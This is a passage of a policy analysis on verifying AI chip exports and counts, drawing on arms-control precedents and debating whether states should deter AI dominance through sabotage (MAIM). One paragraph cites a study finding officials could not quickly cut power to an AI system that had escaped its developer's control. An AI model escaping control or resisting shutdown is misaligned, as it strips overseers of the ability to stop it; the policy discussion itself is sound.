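The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a vote of 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

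Supporters then tried to attach the bill to Congress's annual defence bill. By 11 November, the Senate's version included it, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing support for chip controls partly to a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

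On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the act in the final defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. Eastland describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. If that wording survives, a company could comply through inspections and records instead of timing chips' replies.

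### The dispute over compulsory checks

Supporters say the checks could help BIS send its few inspectors to the buyers whose chips had stopped replying or seemed to have moved. Brass and Aarne add that reliable checks could reduce the need for broad export bans, since a government might allow sales to a risky country if it could tell whether the chips stayed there.

The cost is low, though estimates differ. Brass and Aarne thought a simple anti-smuggling system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million is only about 0.05% of the $26 billion cost of a gigawatt site's servers and network. CSET found timed replies to be the cheapest of the main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista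 que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Opponents first questioned whether the system would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Others had objected that changing a chip's design takes two to three years, far longer than the 180 days originally allowed. Petrie replies that the necessary key is already in the chips, so Nvidia would need only a firmware update. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account.

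The objection about feasibility is weaker now that Nvidia requires customers to use its own location software. But it is easier to report which country a cooperative customer's chips are in than to catch a determined smuggler, and the association is right that nobody has shown how well the system works against smugglers on a large scale.

Nvidia objects on security grounds that chips should contain no "backdoors" or "kill switches", which are hidden ways to enter a system or turn it off. Critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a US government plan from the 1990s that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. The Center for AI Safety responds that timing a chip's replies gives nobody access to the computer, and that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. Both points are fair, but a poorly written update could still introduce a flaw. Owners would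 also have to let messages from landmark servers through their firewalls, which highly secure sites try to avoid. For sites with no internet connection, the Center for AI Safety suggests on-site audits instead.

The fear of kill switches also has some basis. Brass and Aarne suggest that future chips could slow down or stop when a location check fails. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Customers abroad may reasonably ask whether a system that only reports location today could later turn their chips off.

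A timed reply reveals little private information. Tao Burga, of the Institute for Progress, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal neither the customer's work nor the chip's exact position. A location accurate only to 30 km or worse is also too imprecise for aiming a missile, so taking part adds little risk for an operator worried about attack. A central register of chips and their addresses, which Brass and Aarne recommend alongside the checks, would be more sensitive and need strong protection. Fleet Intelligence also collects more data than a timed reply requires, including how heavily the customer uses each chip.

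Nvidia worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and buy from competitors such as Huawei. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), China summoned the company in July 2025 to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Transformer counters that Chinese chips remain far behind in quality and quantity, which leaves most buyers with little choice for now. Nvidia has decided to impose its own software on foreign neoclouds, which suggests that it expects to keep them as customers. They may still object more strongly to a check run by the American government than to Nvidia's software.

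People also disagree about how much smuggling matters. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. But few checks exist, so authorities and journalists may have found only a small part of the total.

### What a passed check does not show

A passed check shows that one chip was in a permitted area when it replied, but gives no information about chips that never take part. A company could register 10,000 chips, pass every check and keep another 10,000 disconnected in a warehouse or a hidden data centre. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method reveals little about where chips are during shipping and storage, before anyone switches them on. Chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme, such as Huawei, would not appear in it.

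The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will pass because they have never left Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict such rentals, but enforcing it requires checking customers' identities. Avellar therefore treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify.

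Signing a random number takes a tiny fraction of a chip's time. For the rest of the day, the chip could be answering customers' questions or training a model that a treaty forbids, and its replies to the location check would be the same either way. A treaty verifier would need other evidence of what the chips were doing, and would have to count the chips on site to find any missing from the register.

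## Inspecting declared sites and counting their chips

To find chips that timed replies miss, a verifier has to visit the owner's sites, count the chips and compare the result with records that the owner doesn't control. An inspection programme would work like this:

1. The owner declares its sites and the serial number of every AI chip at each one.
2. The verifier compares the declaration with manufacturers' sales records.
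3. Inspectors visit a site, draw serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips.
4. Before leaving, they seal the equipment or install cameras.
5. Monitors watch the entrances for chips going in or out.
6. Inspectors return at intervals to check the seals and draw a new sample.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such measures by feasibility and by how long they would take to design and introduce. The table shows which of the paper's ratings apply to each step.

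| Step | Measure rated | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparison with sales | Inspectors, cameras and stock audits at chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Count | Counting chips and checking their identities on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Proof of identity | Identifiers that are hard to forge | High | 1–3 years |
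| Seals | Tamper-evident chips or packaging | High | 1–5 years |
| Entrances | Gates, fences and cameras under joint monitoring | High | Under 2 years |

A "high" rating means no known major technical obstacle. Most of the estimates carry low confidence, and all assume political will as strong as in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They also assume a few million AI chips worldwide, but manufacturers have now produced about 20 million. A year is probably enough to open a register but not to complete it.

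There is also little practical experience with inspections. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for monitoring AI training, urged companies to practise inspections with governments and non-profit groups. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, still listed pilot programmes among the field's unmet needs. Nvidia's planned visits to foreign neoclouds could provide some experience, though customers have more reason to cooperate with their supplier than a state has to cooperate with a rival's inspectors.

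### What an owner would declare

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns chips and declaring how they are used. A declaration of use would cover models, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Counting chips requires only the ownership declaration, which lists who has which chips and where.

The rules would apply to owners of thousands of chips. The threshold needs a safety margin because an owner could leave some chips undeclared and also do undeclared work on declared ones. If an agreement aims to stop anyone from secretly using 10,000 chips, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind of cheating at about 5,000.

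Ordinary serial numbers offer little protection because a determined cheat could put a missing chip's number on a spare one. A chip that signs a message with its own secret key, as in the location check, is harder to impersonate. Some existing chips may need changes before inspectors can rely on these signatures, so the table allows one to three years.

### Drawing a random sample

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see the matching chips. Each draw has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is present, so the chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

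*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact formula. If k of n declared chips are missing and inspectors check m of them, the chance of drawing at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m chips from n. The table applies it to a declaration of 100,000 chips.

| Chips checked | 1,000 missing | 100 missing | 10 missing |
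|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 97% |

For a 95% chance of finding a gap, the number of chips inspectors need to check is about three divided by the share missing. For a given share, the total number of chips declared hardly matters, so checking 300 is enough to find a 1% gap among 100,000 chips or among ten million. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training site. To find a gap of 1,000 chips among ten million, inspectors would have to check about 30,000.

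If 100 chips stay missing, one visit with 300 checks has a 26% chance of finding the gap, and four such visits raise the chance to 70%.

These probabilities hold only if the owner can't manipulate the test. The owner must submit the list before the draw and have no influence over which numbers are drawn. It must also produce the chips quickly, so that it has no time to fetch them from a hidden site. Inspectors should check neighbouring sites on the same day, since an owner could otherwise show the same chips at more than one.

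For each chip drawn, the inspector would check the serial number and look for signs of tampering. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, including records of what each chip has run. At that rate, 15 inspectors could check a sample of 300 chips in about a week, while checking all of 100,000 chips would take 100 inspectors a year. The same paper estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide closely enough to catch a training run about half the size of GPT-4's. Monitoring 20 million chips would take roughly twice as many inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

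A gap does not prove cheating. If a site with 100,000 chips replaces 3% of them a year, about 58 chips leave every week. A register that is a week out of date would then show about 58 false gaps, and a sample of 300 would include at least one of them on about one visit in six. Inspectors therefore need repair records and a procedure for unclear results. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster and finally partial penalties.

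### Finding chips that nobody declared

The sample tests whether the declared chips exist, but not whether the owner declared all of its chips. As with the location check, an owner with 100,000 declared chips and another 20,000 in a secret building would pass even if inspectors checked every declared chip.

The verifier can start from manufacturers' sales records instead of the owner's declaration. Suppose the records show that the owner bought 120,000 chips. The verifier can subtract those that the owner has resold or scrapped and ask where the rest are. It can also draw serial numbers from the records. If one in six of those chips is hidden, a random sample of 17 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one hidden chip. The owner would then have to produce the chip, show who bought it or hand over its remains.

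Inspectors at a declared site can also choose chips in the racks and look them up in the register. Electricity use provides another check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. If a site declares 100,000 H100s but draws 160 MW, the extra 30 MW could power about 23,000 more. This check works poorly where chips of different generations, or ordinary servers, share the building.

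*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies heavily on comparing declared clusters with records of chip distribution. It argues that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for states that import their chips, but a state with its own chip factories controls the companies that supply the sales records, so the verifier would have to monitor the factories as well.

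Monitoring production is practical because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes filming the key machines and then recording every transfer until a chip reaches its final owner. If chips go missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Chips are harder to track after fabrication because many more companies cut up and package the finished silicon.

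Records of future production can't account for chips already sold through shell companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are untraced, enough to fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Exemptions for small buyers could create another gap. If anyone could own 100 chips without reporting them, a state could collect 100,000 through 1,000 cooperative buyers.

Searching for secret buildings is unlikely to close these gaps, because small buildings are hard to find. Baker and colleagues consider such searches a supplement and expect more from tracing chips and from whistleblowers. A secret project depends on its staff keeping quiet, and the published credits for GPT-4 name 287 people at OpenAI.

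A well-informed violator will choose the form of cheating that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would find missing declared chips with 95% probability but a hidden cluster with only 30%, the programme's chance of catching that violator is about 30%. Larger samples at declared sites would not raise that chance, so the money would be better spent on sales records and informants.

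### Watching the gates between visits

A chip count goes out of date when chips enter or leave the site. Joint monitoring of the entrances keeps the count current, and the fences and cameras that large data centres already have are probably sufficient if the verifier can share control of them.

Gates are best at catching large movements. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,000 chips in their servers weigh about 16 tonnes. But an employee could carry a single chip out in a rucksack, and searching everyone at a busy site would be slow and unpopular.

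Random sampling can reveal small thefts that gates miss. If employees took ten chips a week for two years, 1,040 would be missing. A sample of 300 from 100,000 declared chips would then have about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip.

### Seals and tamper-evident enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, but does not prevent them from doing so. It may be a seal with a random pattern that inspectors photograph and compare at the next visit, or a case that can't be opened without visible damage. Inspectors can use one to check that a chip is still in the server where they left it, or that nobody has altered a monitoring device.

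Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish tamper-evident enclosures from tamper-responsive ones, which permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in. Tamper-evident enclosures are enough to verify what has already happened if inspectors examine a sample of them. A promise about the future requires tamper-responsive enclosures, because a state that has decided to leave an agreement openly won't care about broken seals.

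Repairs are the main practical difficulty. A site that replaces 3,000 chips a year has to open about eight sealed units a day. Either inspectors must live nearby and reseal the units, or the operator must record each repair and keep the broken parts. A tamper-responsive enclosure also has to distinguish a technician from an intruder, because a false alarm destroys an expensive chip.

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from their leaders. On a $38 billion site, that would be $380–760 million, $1.9 billion and $7.6 billion. They estimate that new chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected chips at the frontier. Enclosures added to existing servers could be in place sooner, but would be easier to separate from the chips they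 protect.

### Keeping models and customer data out of sight

An inspector counting chips has no reason to log in to a computer. The operator's technician can remove a server and show its serial numbers, while an escort makes sure the inspector sees nothing else. Baker and colleagues point out that escorts accompanied inspectors throughout decades of nuclear arms control.

An operator that won't admit inspectors can send the selected servers to a neutral place. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests removing the storage drives first, and the memory on AI chips loses its contents when the power is off. This option interrupts more work because a random sample of 300 chips would come from almost as many servers, which together hold 1,200–2,400 chips, or up to 2.4% of a site with 100,000.

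Cameras raise more security concerns because they stay in the building and the operator may suspect that they contain a hidden transmitter. To limit what could leak, the cameras can point at the racks instead of the screens, and inspectors can view the recordings on site. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, open design for monitoring devices, scan every device and take a random few apart. Even with these measures, an escorted inspector with a list fits the draft SL5 security rules better than a camera built abroad.

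*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because the other secrets there would make inspection much harder.

### Missile factory gates under the INF and START treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's factory gates for years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk factory, which had assembled the SS-20, continued to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, so satellite images could not show which one was leaving the plant.

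The treaty's inspection protocol let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories. American inspectors went to Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors to a plant in Magna, Utah. A fence surrounded the monitored area, and any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave through a single gate with one road and one railway line. Inspectors could look inside a missile's canister only eight times a year. From 1990, an X-ray machine at Votkinsk let them identify the type of missile in a closed canister without revealing its whole design.

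The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) used the same method to count missiles that were limited instead of banned. Inspectors recorded mobile missiles as they left the factory, and each missile had its own identifying number. The missiles could then move around deployment areas of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display a base's mobile launchers in the open so that satellites could see them. Each side could therefore check the total without always knowing where every missile was.

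*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites START's monitoring rules as a precedent for gates at data centres, but those rules are closer to monitoring chip factories, because in both cases a count at the source limits the total wherever the items go afterwards. The main difference is the size of the items. A missile stage needs a railway wagon or a heavy lorry, whereas one person can lift a standard carrier for 25 silicon wafers, which has room for about 1,500 unfinished chips as large as the H100. A chip factory would therefore need much more thorough checks than Votkinsk did, along with an inventory of its wafers.

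### Counting MX missiles without revealing their shelters

The American plan for the MX, a large nuclear missile, went further in separating the number of missiles from their location. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) dates the search for new ways to base missiles to the mid-1960s, when it became clear that fixed targets would eventually be vulnerable. In 1979 President Carter chose to hide the missiles among many identical shelters. *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX Missile* (1980), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists 200 planned missiles and 4,600 shelters, with deployment starting in 1986.

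Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* explained that an attacker would have to aim at all the shelters to hit all the missiles. That would take at least 23 warheads for each missile destroyed.

The Soviet Union also had to be able to confirm that the United States had not put 4,600 missiles in the 4,600 shelters. Under the plan, crews would assemble each missile where satellites could see it, take it to its cluster along a special road and close the road behind it. The shelters would have removable roof panels so that satellites could check that each cluster held only one missile. A transporter would visit every shelter in the cluster, leaving the missile in one and pretending to deliver it to the others. The Soviet Union would know the number of missiles and the position of every shelter, but not which shelter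 in a cluster was occupied.

According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, the left objected to the plan's cost and its effect on deterrence, while some on the right complained that an arms treaty had dictated the basing method. In a later review, GAO warned that without a limit on Soviet warheads the system might need more shelters, missile defences or both, and questioned whether all the verification features were necessary. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared the shelters with the alternatives. President Reagan abandoned the shelters that October, so nobody found out whether the missiles would have stayed hidden in practice.

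### Whether AI chips could be hidden in the same way

The MX plan suited missiles because they needed little power on standby and a dummy could imitate them. A training site has neither advantage. To hide a one-gigawatt cluster among 23 sites, an operator would need 22 extra sets of land, buildings and utilities. At $12 billion each, these would cost $264 billion, about seven times as much as the real site. Each empty site would also have to use a gigawatt, or observers could identify it by its cool, silent equipment. Together, the 23 sites would draw 23 GW, more than the 15.7 GW total for all the sites Epoch AI tracks.

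A missile can also be moved after each inspection to make its location secret again, but a site with a fixed power supply can't, so inspectors who learn its location will know it permanently.

Part of the idea still works for smaller clusters. An owner could give the verifier an encrypted list of addresses that the owner can't change later, and the verifier could choose a few at random for the owner to reveal. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* analyses this kind of arrangement for data in general. If each entry has a 10% chance of being revealed, the verifier would select at least one of 50 false entries more than 99% of the time, but a single false entry only 10% of the time. Each round also reveals more of the list, so after five independent rounds at 10%, the verifier would know about 41% of the addresses.

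Sending sampled servers to a neutral place reveals even less, because inspectors can confirm that the chips exist without learning where they came from. But inspectors then can't search the building that housed them for undeclared chips or watch its gates, so the verifier has to rely more on sales records.

The addresses of the largest sites are usually public already. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use declarations to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, some of them on submarines whose positions they did not disclose. A company's data centre has no comparable protection. A visit could also reveal which equipment supplies which hall. Inspectors who are only counting chips don't need to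 see the power and cooling plant, so an agreement could keep them out of it.

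## Choosing between protection, dispersal and openness

Hardening, dispersal and concealment all aim to make an AI site harder to destroy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should want the most ambitious AI projects, including their own, to stay easy to destroy. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. If they are right, protecting a site too well could provoke an attack on it.

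### The argument for staying vulnerable

The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would sabotage its project before they let it finish.
2. Rivals can do this, because a project of that size is easy to see and hard to defend.
3. Hardening the project would take years and a great deal of money, and rivals would take it as a sign of hostile intent.
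4. States should therefore leave their projects open to attack, tell each other what would provoke one, build far from cities and accept inspection.

A government sabotaging a rival's AI project would start with the mildest methods. It would spy on the project, then disrupt it secretly, then launch open cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only if the work continued. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, and each stage gives the rival a chance to stop. If every government expects this response, none should make a bid for dominance.

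Wildeford and Delaney criticize the proposal for blurring a prediction with a recommendation. A reader can accept the prediction that China would sabotage an American project and still conclude that the United States should harden its sites as fast as it can.

### The comparison with the 1972 missile defence treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deliberate vulnerability to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The treaty allowed each country to defend two areas with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might have thought it could strike first and survive the weakened reply. Its rival would have feared this and built more missiles. By giving up nationwide defences, each government left its cities exposed and reassured the other. The United States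 withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The comparison leaves out that both countries could still protect their missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so neither could disarm the other by striking first. Under MAIM, the AI projects are exposed. Some mutual restraint remains, because a state that loses its data centres can still fire missiles at the attacker's. But a state with a weak AI industry has little to lose from such an exchange, and IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects.

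Missile defences were also easier for a rival to recognise than backup generators and concrete roofs, which have ordinary commercial uses. Missile defences needed huge radars and launch sites that had no other use, and a rival could watch their construction by satellite for years.

### Whether rivals would fear for their survival

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would let one state dominate the world. The leading state's advantage might stay small, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote. China might also steal the leading model, and a country with working nuclear weapons is hard to dominate however good its rival's AI is.

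Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. A rival that was a few months behind might then fall years behind.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a state that built artificial general intelligence (AGI) might still fail to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. AGI here means AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. The argument weakens the case for attacking a project on the grounds that it has reached human level, but it applies less to superintelligence, the danger that MAIM addresses.

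Chinese leaders' beliefs about superintelligence matter more here than whether fear of it is justified, because leaders who doubt it is possible will not risk a war to stop it. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but that Chinese developers are not guided by it the way Silicon Valley is.

### Whether they could see the danger in time

A threat of sabotage works best if both sides know what would trigger it. Nuclear powers could hardly mistake a nuclear attack for anything else, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is almost the last possible moment to react. MIRI wants to prevent the development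 of superintelligence altogether, and it proposes earlier red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. But a recursion would be harder to notice than a power grid failure, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether people or AI systems direct the research.

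In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why rivals would struggle to see enough:

- Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure than American models.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
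- A government would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that the United States could detect a secret Soviet nuclear test far more easily than it can judge a rival's progress in AI.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has started a forbidden project, and that an agency raises the alarm in 90% of such cases and in 10% of harmless ones. About two thirds of its alarms would be false. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but blame this on the race to superintelligence, and they expect the escalation ladder to limit the consequences of early mistakes. That is a fair defence as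 long as governments have time to escalate slowly, but a government that expects a breakthrough within weeks may skip the mild stages.

Inspection would reduce the uncertainty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand it. MIRI calls this argument circular, because a state needs inspection to know when its threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with ordinary spying and add inspection later.

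### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers can return to a checkpoint from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them without stopping them. War games are weak evidence, but estimates of recovery from strikes support the same conclusion. Even a country that loses 90% of its compute may lose no more than about six months of research if it keeps buying chips.

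The threat of delay may not persuade a state to stop its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. The state might therefore continue and hope that the sabotage fails. To make it stop, the rival would have to threaten something other than the AI project, and MIRI considers such threats much more likely to lead to war.

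Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because the threat forces the other side to spend money on protection instead of research, and early attacks show that worse ones may follow. They also say that sabotage works even if nobody knows who did it, which is hard to reconcile with its use as a warning. Large training runs break down every few hours anyway, so a developer could mistake anonymous sabotage for bad luck, and its government would not be warned.

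A state that admits to sabotage must expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might judge even sabotage by cyberattack too dangerous.

Delaney later tried to put numbers on the argument in a review that IAPS republished. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that someone can take the argument seriously and still think it will probably fail.

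### Whether hardening provokes or deters

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its project and refuses inspection confirms its belligerent intentions. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy of deterrence by denial, in which a state discourages attacks by making them unlikely to succeed. Under this policy, the United States would harden its sites, hide how far its projects had advanced and promise massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

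*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better cybersecurity let projects resist hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. IAPS therefore lists giving up the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. This would be a serious drawback, because a network that a Chinese agency can enter to sabotage a model is also open to thieves who may want to steal the model and sell it.

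Whether protection provokes a rival depends mainly on what it protects against. Guards and a spare transformer help against saboteurs and accidents but hardly affect a great power's ability to destroy a site. Burying a gigawatt cluster would reduce that ability, but the digging would be visible for years before the site opened, giving the rival a reason to attack while it still could. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow is mixed evidence on whether burying a site provokes a rival. Its discovery deepened Western suspicion of Iran, but no one bombed it for almost 16 years after Western leaders revealed it in 2009.

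Dispersal also makes sabotage harder, although companies usually disperse to find electricity. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending MAIM suggests that states could agree to keep their compute centralised even after training no longer requires it. Developers would then have to give up power supplies and spare capacity elsewhere so that their sites stayed vulnerable to sabotage.

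Protecting a site can also make it harder for the site's own government to shut it down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. A government that allows more on-site power could require a tested shutdown procedure in return.

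### Building far from cities

Remote siting would limit the deaths from a strike and so reduce the pressure to retaliate. The site must also have its own infrastructure, because an attack on a substation it shares with a town can black out the town even if no bomb falls nearby. IAPS therefore describes sites that are both remote and separate from important military and civilian infrastructure.

A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, so it may be easier to order and to justify under the rule of proportionality. Supporters of MAIM accept this because they want the threat of a strike to be credible. Operators have no such interest, but remote land gives them room for wide fences and separate buildings, so remote siting suits both policies.

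### The dispute over striking Chinese data centres in 2026

The CNAS report of August 2026, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, brought the idea of attacking data centres to a wider audience. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks cyberattacks on a leading state's AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. The recommendations in CNAS's summary are milder than the headline suggests. They include an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first.

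*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared talk of such strikes to terrorism and warned of war between two nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja had predicted that governments would come to accept sabotage as self-defence. The commentary shows no sign of such acceptance, though a state newspaper would probably condemn strikes in public whatever Chinese planners thought in private.

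Diplomacy has made a little more progress. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks. Governments could use it to explain what would alarm them, as MAIM requires, without first threatening anyone's data centres.

### Telling a verifier without telling an attacker

If an owner gives a verifier a site's address, it may reach an attacker through a spy, a hacker or a careless official. A rival state acting as verifier may itself be the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this tension between security and transparency. They hope that AI systems could one day inspect a project and report only whether it breaks the rules, but both sides would first have to trust the inspecting system.

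The cost of disclosure depends on what the attacker already knows.

| Type of site | What disclosure adds | What a verifier could accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Large, announced campus | The exact number and type of chips | Little reason to withhold the address |
| One of many ordinary-looking data centres | Which buildings to hit | The region, with timed replies from the chips |
| Small, hidden site | Everything an attacker lacked | A sealed address, or sampled servers sent to a neutral place |
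| Mobile containers | Their position until the next move | A total count, with occasional displays |

A register is most dangerous for dispersed sites, because one leak exposes them all. In the earlier example of 20 hidden sites, an attacker finds an average of two a year and has almost no chance of finding all 20. If the operator registers every address and the register has a 5% chance of leaking, the average rises only to 2.9, but the chance that the attacker learns all 20 addresses rises to 5%.

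Separate registers for different regions would limit the damage. Decoys like the MX plan's empty shelters would be too expensive.

### An operator in a war zone

The dispute over MAIM hardly applies to a company with a data centre in the Gulf, and adding a concrete roof will not provoke Iran. The operator should protect its halls and cooling equipment against drones, separate its buildings and store spare parts. It also needs backups in another country, because spreading the site across the UAE would limit the loss from one raid but leave every part within range of later ones.

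Training can happen elsewhere, so the operator should use the Gulf mainly for inference. It should also keep military work out of the building, because that work can make the building a lawful target. The operator would give up some cheap power and some government contracts, and would have to pay for spare capacity abroad. Spare parts are cheap by comparison. Ten spare transformers at $10 million each would cost $100 million, while insuring a $38 billion site at wartime Gulf prices would cost $1.9 billion.

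A lasting peace would justify more training in the region, and falling insurance prices would be a better sign of that peace than official statements. If Iran began to hit data centres regularly with large missiles, protective roofs would no longer help, and moving training abroad would make more sense than building underground.

### An operator facing lone saboteurs

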